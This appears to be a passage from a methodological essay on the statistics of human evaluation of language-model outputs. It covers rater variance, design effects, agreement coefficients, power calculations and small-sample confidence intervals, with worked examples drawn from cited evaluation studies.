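Here x is 1 for an AI consultation and 0 for a human one, μ is the average human score, and Δ is the AI's average lead. The rater's leniency is s, and r is how much more than average the rater favours the AI. Similarly, c is how high the case's scores tend to be, d is how much the AI's lead on that case differs from the average, and e is the remaining noise. The rater and case terms are "crossed" because each rater judges many cases and more than one rater judges each case. In a pairwise comparison of rationales, x disappears and the left side becomes the log-odds that A wins.

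Many studies include s but leave out r. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes. The AI's answers scored 0.78 points higher than clinicians' answers, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. The statistical model allowed for some raters being stricter than others, but not for some favouring the AI more than others. If the six had differed as much as the four audiologists did, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 1.5. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) analyses experts' scores for simulated counselling in Japanese. Its model likewise accounts only for how high each evaluator's and each transcript's scores tend to be.

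Differences in rater strictness can still be worth modelling. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), where raters scored teams' creative proposals, these differences made up 54% of the variance that the experimental conditions and tasks did not explain. If raters score different mixtures of systems, leaving strictness out of the model can distort the comparison between systems.

### The design effect

Judgements by the same person overlap in what they tell us, just as correlated answers about sub-dimensions do. If each rater makes m judgements, and two judgements by the same rater correlate at ρ, dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones:

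design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The four audiologists supplied 115 differences between an AI score and a human score, or about 29 each. The published results imply that the variance between raters is about 0.49 and the variance between one rater's cases is about 0.48, so ρ is about 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.48) ≈ 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 28 × 0.5 = 15, so the 115 differences carry as much information as about 115 / 15 ≈ 8 independent ones.

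Adding more cases would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judgements approaches a limit as m grows. That limit is the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 4 / 0.5 = 8, and these raters were already close to it. A fifth rater would raise the limit to 10.

The value of ρ depends on what raters are judging. Raters who check dates against an encyclopedia should differ little in which system they favour, so ρ would be low and a few raters might be enough. For tone or politeness, where personal taste matters more, ρ is probably higher.

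### What happens when the analysis ignores raters

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often ignoring differences between raters leads to false findings. For 100 news articles, sixty native English speakers judged summaries by four systems and by people. Steen and Markert used these judgements to estimate how much raters varied in strictness and in their preferences among systems. They then generated artificial data with the same variation among raters and articles, but with all the systems equally good.

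A correct test at the 0.05 threshold should find a difference in 5% of datasets where none exists. When three raters judged everything, tests that did not account for the raters found a difference in about 40% of these datasets. With 60 raters, they found one in about 8%.

Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries published between 2017 and 2019, and only 26 fully described how judgements were divided among annotators. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether 300 judgements came from three people or 300. Steen and Markert recommend using mixed-effects models, or dividing raters and documents into separate groups and treating each group's average as one data point.

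### Why a few raters give a poor estimate of rater variance

A mixed-effects model must estimate how much raters differ, and this study has only four raters to estimate it from. The estimated standard deviation of the audiologists' differences is 0.71, but its 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 2.6. Without R3, the estimate falls to 0.38. The design effect of 15 is just as uncertain because it is based on the same four people.

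Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, studied this problem with simulated data about plants on two to eight mountains, which are analogous to raters. When temperature affected plants differently on each mountain, models that did not account for the mountains gave false positives 20% of the time, or 80% when the mountains differed more. Mixed-effects models did much better, but with fewer than five mountains they often estimated the variation between mountains as zero. When this happened in one set of simulations, the false-positive rate was about 10%.

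Raters can still differ when the estimated variance between them is zero. The model then leaves out their differences, so its interval is too narrow. Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with a mixed-effects model however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects if the estimated variance is zero. With fixed effects, the conclusion of a study of rationales would cover only the raters who took part.

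Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups, and Oberpriller and colleagues recommend at least eight. With three or four raters, it is most informative to publish each person's result, as Li and colleagues did.

### PragAlign: nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers

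*PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) tests three ways of having a model draft a reply to a message. "Direct" passes the request straight to the model. "Rule" adds a general instruction about relationship, channel and tone. The third method, also called PragAlign, first works out what is known about the situation and may ask the user one question.

Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers each ranked the three replies for ten scenarios, in their own language. The replies were unlabelled and in random order. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

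| Method | Chinese speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| Rule | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 1.97 |

The researchers used the Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than they would by chance. With three options, the test statistic is the number of rankings times the sum of squared distances from the middle rank, 2. For the Chinese speakers:

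90 × (0.31² + 0.08² + 0.39²) ≈ 22.9

Any value above 5.99 is significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers then compared the methods in pairs with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests and Holm's correction, and PragAlign beat both others. For the Japanese speakers, the Friedman statistic is about 1.4 (p = 0.497), so they made no further comparisons.

These tests treat the 90 rankings as independent, although they came from nine people. Zhong and Hachisuka acknowledge the problem and publish each participant's average ranks. By a rough calculation, the Chinese result would stay significant if the design effect were below 22.9 / 5.99 ≈ 3.8. With ten rankings per person, this means the correlation among one person's rankings, ρ, must be below about 0.31. Rankings of the same scenario may also be correlated, which would lower this limit.

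Counting raters leads to a similar conclusion. PragAlign had the best average rank for eight of the nine Chinese speakers. If the three methods were equally good, each would lead for a given rater about a third of the time, and the probability of PragAlign leading for at least eight of the nine would be about 0.001. PragAlign led for none of the three Japanese speakers, which would happen 30% of the time by chance.

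Three raters are too few to show that PragAlign doesn't work in Japanese, but the two groups may really differ. If chance alone had determined which eight of the twelve raters favoured PragAlign, all eight would be Chinese speakers only 2% of the time. The comparison was unplanned, and because the groups read different texts, it does not show whether culture or wording made the difference.

Zhong and Hachisuka also average the two languages with equal weight, which gives PragAlign the best overall rank, 1.79. This stops the larger Chinese group from dominating, but gives each Japanese speaker three times as much influence as each Chinese speaker.

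### CaLMQA: one annotator per language

An earlier study, *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024), used a more suitable model but had even fewer raters per language. It collected questions in 23 languages and had native speakers of English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi judge three models' answers. One annotator per language graded answers to 20 questions from "unusable" to "excellent".

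Arora and colleagues analysed the grades with a cumulative link mixed model. This kind of model uses only the order of the grades, so it does not assume that the step from "poor" to "average" is as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". Their model included annotators as random effects nested within languages, meaning that each annotator judged items in only one language, whereas crossed raters would judge items in several.

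In the model, an answer by Mixtral 8x22B had a 94% chance of getting a lower grade than one by GPT-4 Turbo. Questions about a particular culture also tended to get worse answers than general questions did.

With one annotator per language, low grades could reflect poor answers or a strict annotator, as with the Hindi scores in *MR3*. Arora and colleagues therefore make no claims about individual languages. Their comparison of the three models is safer because each annotator graded all three. But the annotator term in their analysis seems to adjust only for strictness, so the very small p-values may still overstate how well the result would hold with five other annotators.

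### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often report an agreement coefficient as evidence that a small panel is reliable. Cohen's κ, for two raters, compares the share of items on which they agree, pₒ, with the share expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The analyst calculates pₑ by assuming that each rater gives each answer as often as they actually did, but to random items. In each row of the table below, two raters judge 100 pairs of rationales by models A and B. They agree on 90 pairs, and the ten disagreements are evenly divided.

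| | Both choose A | Both choose B | Disagree | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even answers | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Uneven answers | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the second row, each rater chooses A 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs even if their answers were unrelated. That leaves only 18 percentage points for agreement above chance. A clear win for one model can therefore lower κ, even though both raters agree on the winner.

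The coefficient also depends on how the analyst labels the answers. If A appeared on the left half the time, and both raters saw the same layout, recording the second row's answers as "left" and "right" could split them evenly again and raise κ to 0.80. Researchers should state which labels they used and publish the raw agreement.

Krippendorff's α uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the answers were shuffled among the items. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgements. It is also lower when raters give some answers much more often than others, and in the second row it is about 0.45.

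Calculating α for scores also requires a rule for how much more a two-point disagreement counts than a one-point one. In *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), three annotators scored 100 outputs from 1 to 5. Their scores gave an α of 0.92 when the calculation used the squared differences between scores, and 0.77 when it used only their order.

Li and colleagues also used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between consultations, which was 0.57 for the overall score. Uneven answers also affected this third measure. Raters mostly answered yes when judging whether the follow-up advice was appropriate, and pairs of raters agreed 83% to 100% of the time, but the intraclass correlation for that question was only 0.33.

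Systems can be compared reliably even when raters show low agreement on individual items. Steen and Markert found an α of only 0.22 for the summaries' coherence scores. But when they repeatedly split the data into halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Averaging several people's ratings also makes the scores of single items more reliable. In Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues' *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), one person's rating of the accuracy of a conversation's recommendations had a reliability of 0.30, compared with 0.69 for the average of about five people's ratings.

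### Agreement does not make a panel representative

Agreement coefficients measure how consistently the panel judged, not whether other people would judge the same way. Four Javanese readers might agree perfectly about the scent of jasmine even if other Indonesians would disagree with them.

A random term for raters does not solve this problem. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* notes that results from such a model apply to new groups only if they come from the same population as the groups in the data. The interval from 0.3 to 2.5 therefore applies to audiologists like R1 to R4, who had all rated consultations before and attended an hour's training with three practice cases. The training may have made their scores more alike than those of audiologists who had not attended it.

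Recruiting similar raters can make a result look more certain. Four friends from one Tokyo office would probably agree more about polite Japanese than four strangers from across Japan. That would raise the agreement coefficient, lower the estimated variance between raters and narrow the confidence interval, but the result would apply to fewer people. To judge how widely it applies, readers need to know how the researchers found the raters, along with details such as each rater's region, age and occupation.

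## How many judgements a comparison needs

Even if a different person supplied every judgement, a small study could easily miss a real preference. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which 65% of people prefer system B to system A. If 25 people give one judgement each, the chance of a significant result is only about 30%. With 100 people, it is over 80%.

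### Deriving the number

With n independent decisive judgements and a true win rate near 0.5, the observed win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5 / √n. At the 0.05 level, a result is significant if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. For 90% of studies to pass that threshold, the true rate must lie a further 1.282 standard deviations beyond it:

δ = (1.96 + 1.282) × 0.5 / √n

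Solving for n gives the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

n = (1.96 + 1.282)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of judgements. The formula counts only decisive judgements, so the total is that count divided by the share of judgements that are decisive. The last two columns give the total for tie rates of 11% and 57%. The first is the median in the Chatbot Arena votes that the paper analyses, and the second is the rate for grounding when Huo and colleagues compared SFT with SFT+RL.

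| True margin δ | Win rate | Decisive judgements | Total with 11% ties | Total with 57% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 | about 75 | about 150 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 | about 300 | about 610 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,052 | about 1,180 | about 2,450 |

A power calculation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges in medicine, gives about 114 observations for a 65% win rate, close to the formula's 117.

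Counting each tie as half a vote for each side does not change these totals much. With 57% ties, a margin of 0.10 among decisive votes shrinks to 0.043 across all votes, and putting 0.043 into the formula gives about 1,420 judgements. That figure is too high because the formula is for votes that are all wins or losses, and counting ties as half votes lowers the variance. Correcting for the lower variance brings the total back to about 610. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that counting ties as half votes raised one requirement from 186 judgements to 300, and at least part of that increase seems to come from using the formula without this correction.

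### Why the formula is a best case

The formula assumes independent judgements, which a small panel can't supply. Suppose there are ten raters, and any two judgements by the same rater correlate at 0.05. The design effect then limits their judgements to the equivalent of 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent ones, however many they make. Detecting a margin of 0.10 would take at least 14 raters with the same correlation.

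The paper checked for correlation only between votes on the same prompt, and found almost none because more than 99.9% of the prompts in its Arena data appeared just once for a given pair of models. It did not check whether votes by the same person were correlated.

Researchers also have to guess δ before they start. The paper recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In its example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgements implies that about 731 are needed. But the 95% interval for the margin in that pilot runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, so the true requirement could be anywhere from 66 judgements to many thousands. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that would matter in practice and plan for that. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible effects.

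### How large margins are in practice

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined 34 model pairs that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts. Six pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires 506 judgements.

The median margin across the 34 pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26 judgements to detect, although the paper's abstract describes most comparisons as having small margins. Difficult comparisons are a minority in this sample, but they may matter most to someone testing a small improvement to a model.

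The paper also reports margins of 0.10 or less for 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of model pairs in a coding arena. These shares are less reliable because some comparisons had as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, two equally good models would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time, and a pair with a true margin of 0.20 would show a margin of 0.10 or less about as often.

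### Why curated prompts can help

In the MT-Bench benchmark, every model answers the same set of structured questions. The paper repeatedly drew 50 judgements per pair of models from MT-Bench and from Arena, and calculated how many standard errors the win rate was from 0.5. The median was 6.6 for MT-Bench and 3.9 for Arena. The paper attributes the difference to preferences depending less on the prompt in MT-Bench. For models tested in both, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench.

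The choice of prompts can affect the margin. Suppose model A's rationales win 80% of comparisons about proverbs and 40% of those about office emails. In an even mix of the two, A wins 60%, so δ is 0.10 and the study needs 263 judgements. With proverbs alone, δ is 0.30 and about 30 judgements are enough, but a reader who generalised from that result would choose A for emails, where it is the worse model.

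The 1.5 figure is weak evidence for this explanation. Nearly every Arena prompt had one judgement per pair, so the win rate for a prompt could only be 0 or 1. MT-Bench had several judgements per question, and averages vary less than single votes even when the questions are just as diverse. MT-Bench's margins were not larger, with a median of 0.285 and 3 of its 15 pairs at 0.10 or less. The 50-judgement comparison also seems to include many more pairs from Arena than from MT-Bench, so the two sets may contain different matchups.

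### Spreading judgements over prompts

The paper proves that when any type of prompt might be the one on which two models differ, no way of dividing a fixed budget of judgements, including concentrating on the most revealing prompts, does much better in the worst case than proportional allocation. If proverbs make up 30% of the prompts of interest, they should get 30% of the judgements.

The proof is based on the weakest point of any other plan, which is the type of prompt it under-samples most. If proverbs get only 10% of the judgements and the models differ only on proverbs, the study collects a third of the useful evidence it could have had. Proportional allocation does not under-sample any type of prompt in this way.

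A two-stage plan can do better if a few types of prompt account for most of the difference. The researcher first collects a few judgements on every type, then spends the rest on the types with the largest margins. In the paper's replay of this plan on existing MT-Bench judgements, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%, and on Arena votes there was no average gain. The first stage also requires a lot of judgements for a small panel. By the paper's rule of thumb, five types would need at least 16 judgements each, or 80 in all, before the main comparison starts.

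In the theorem, a difference in either direction is something to detect. If A is better at proverbs and worse by the same margin at emails, the models differ, but the overall margin is zero, and no number of judgements will be enough to identify an overall winner.

### More raters or more items?

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used datasets with unusually many raters to study how to divide a budget between raters and items. In DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In a toxicity dataset, 17,280 people labelled 107,620 social media comments, which were grouped into batches of 20 with the same raters for every comment in a batch.

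The simulation compared two models, both made by resampling people's labels. Model A's labels came straight from the data, and model B's were the same except that 30% were changed at random, so a good test should find A closer to human opinion. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings, among those tried, at which the difference became significant, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

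| Dataset | Comparison based on | New raters for every item | Raters shared across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | most common label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES | full distribution of labels | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | most common label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity | full distribution of labels | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

The last column is more realistic because real raters judge many items. Earlier simulations, including *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), treated ratings of different items as independent. Allowing for shared raters made results less significant. In DICES, the p-value for the most common label rose from 0.019 to 0.045 at the same budget. When only 20% of model B's labels were changed, the comparison using the most common label never reached significance, even with 50,000 ratings.

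The best balance between more items and more raters per item also depends on what the researcher measures. One rating per item was enough for the most common toxicity label, which left more ratings for new comments. Measuring how opinion was divided took many more raters per item. In DICES, the best use of 1,000 ratings was to have 100 people judge each of ten conversations.

A panel of five can't copy that design, and the simulations are a limited guide to what it should do instead. Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters and drew up to 100 ratings per item from those five, but repeated draws from the same people add no information about how other raters would judge. The simulated models also differed only by random errors, whereas real rationales can differ in how detailed they are, and raters may disagree about how much detail they prefer. The general finding that shared raters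 make results less certain should still apply.

Evidence from small panels favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated studies in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using ratings from 13 professional translators who marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. For the same total number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents. Riley's team warn that the answer could differ for other tasks or less expert raters.

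These findings are easier to reconcile once we separate ratings per item from the number of people. In DICES, going from 5 to 100 ratings per item brings in 95 more people. In a fixed panel, it only makes the same people judge the same items. The variance of an estimated margin is roughly:

V(raters) / number of raters + V(items) / number of items + V(noise) / number of judgements

Suppose the three variances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. For 200 judgements, the standard errors would be:

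| Design | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|
| 5 raters, all judging the same 40 items | 0.063 |
| 5 raters, each judging 40 different items | 0.057 |
| 10 raters, each judging 20 different items | 0.047 |

With five raters, the standard error would never fall below 0.045 however many items they judged, so ten raters judging 20 items each would do nearly as well as five judging an unlimited number. If no more native speakers can be recruited, the raters should mostly judge different items from one another, with a small shared set to measure agreement.

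Model judges have a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the reliability of benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single judge, reliability could not exceed 0.60 on MT-Bench or 0.79 on Arena-Hard, however many questions the benchmark had. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions took 25 judges on MT-Bench and two on Arena-Hard.

### Three workers and 100 items

Small studies were already the norm when Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. They collected 117 comparisons of scores from 41 papers. In 69% of them, raters judged 100 or fewer items, and 57% had three ratings per item. About a third did not report the number of ratings per item.

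To find out what such studies could detect, Card's team used larger datasets to estimate how much scores vary between workers and items. They then simulated studies with a known difference between two models and counted how often a mixed-effects test detected it. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, studies with three workers and 100 items had less than 80% power unless the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even when scores varied less, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

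The same simulation method works for pairwise comparisons of rationales. A researcher can specify the expected tie rate, the number of raters and how much their preferences differ, then see how often the planned analysis detects a margin of 0.10. Unlike the 2.63 formula, simulation does not require the judgements to be independent.

### Intervals for small samples

A confidence interval shows which win rates are compatible with the data. The usual one relies on the normal approximation, which treats chance variation as a symmetric bell curve:

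p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For SFT+RL's 11 wins in 12 on grounding, the formula gives 0.917 ± 0.156, or 0.760 to 1.073. The upper end is impossible because a win rate can't exceed 1. The formula does worse with 12 wins in 12, where it gives an interval of zero width, implying complete certainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that the approximation needs large samples. When the true rate is near 0 or 1, chance variation is lopsided, and an extreme result also makes the estimated standard error too small. In their simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also failed. It can't help with 12 wins in 12, because every resample would contain 12 wins.

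The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the win rate p at which 11 or more wins would occur just 2.5% of the time:

12p¹¹(1 − p) + p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.615

Its upper end is the rate at which 11 or fewer wins would occur 2.5% of the time:

1 − p¹² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.998

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each win rate before the study. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 11 wins and 1 loss, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to p¹¹(1 − p). This gives the Beta(12, 2) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 0.640 to 0.981.

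| Method | 95% interval for 11 wins in 12 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.760 to 1.073 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.615 to 0.998 |
| Wilson | 0.646 to 0.985 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.640 to 0.981 |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian interval or Wilson's, which corrects the normal approximation. The choice matters little here, because all three valid intervals exclude 0.5 and range from a modest preference to a nearly unanimous one.

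The prior can matter more. A researcher who expected the two judges to be close might use a Beta(10, 10) prior, which puts most of its probability on win rates between about 0.3 and 0.7. The interval would then run from about 0.49 to 0.81 and just include an even split.

None of these calculations accounts for the same rater making several judgements. When Bowyer's team simulated questions grouped around shared passages, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Judgements grouped by rater should be modelled the same way.

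### Why significant results overstate the effect

In the example with 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer B. The true figure is 65%, so every study that finds a significant preference for B overstates it. The average win rate in those studies would be about 76%, which is 26 percentage points above an even split instead of the true 15. With 100 people, the threshold is 61%, and the average significant result would be between 66% and 67%.

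The problem is worse with 12 decisive judgements, where only a split of 10 to 2 or wider is significant. If the true margin were 0.10, the chance of a significant result in the right direction would be only 8%, and any such result would overstate the margin at least threefold. About one significant result in 30 would favour the wrong model.

SFT+RL's margin of 0.42 on grounding is therefore probably too high. It stands out partly because it had the smallest p-value of the 20 results in its table, and choosing the most striking of many results exaggerates effects further. Anyone planning a repeat should assume a much smaller margin. Under the formula, a margin of 0.42 requires about 15 decisive judgements, while 0.20 requires 66.

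Publication can spread the distortion. If researchers publish only significant results, a reader who averages several small published studies will also overestimate the effect.

### What a null result means

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Raters in *SpeechCritic* preferred SFT's rationales to Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 10 to 7 overall, with nine ties. Excluding ties, the Wilson interval for SFT's win rate runs from 0.36 to 0.78. Gemini could be clearly better, or SFT could be better by a wide margin, so this result is not evidence that the two are equal.

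Calculating power from the observed difference doesn't help because, as Card and colleagues point out, the result is only the p-value in another form. For example, a result that just reaches the 0.05 threshold always has an "observed power" of about 50%. Reporting the margin that the study could have detected, about 1.62 / √n, is more useful. With 17 decisive judgements that margin is 0.39, so the study was likely to detect a difference only if one judge won nearly 90% of the time.

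To show that two models are practically equal, a researcher should decide in advance which margins are too small to matter, such as anything under 0.10. The data support practical equality if the whole interval for δ, by convention a 90% interval, lies between −0.10 and 0.10. If the models really are equal, about 270 independent decisive judgements give a 90% chance of passing this test, slightly more than are needed to detect a margin of 0.10.
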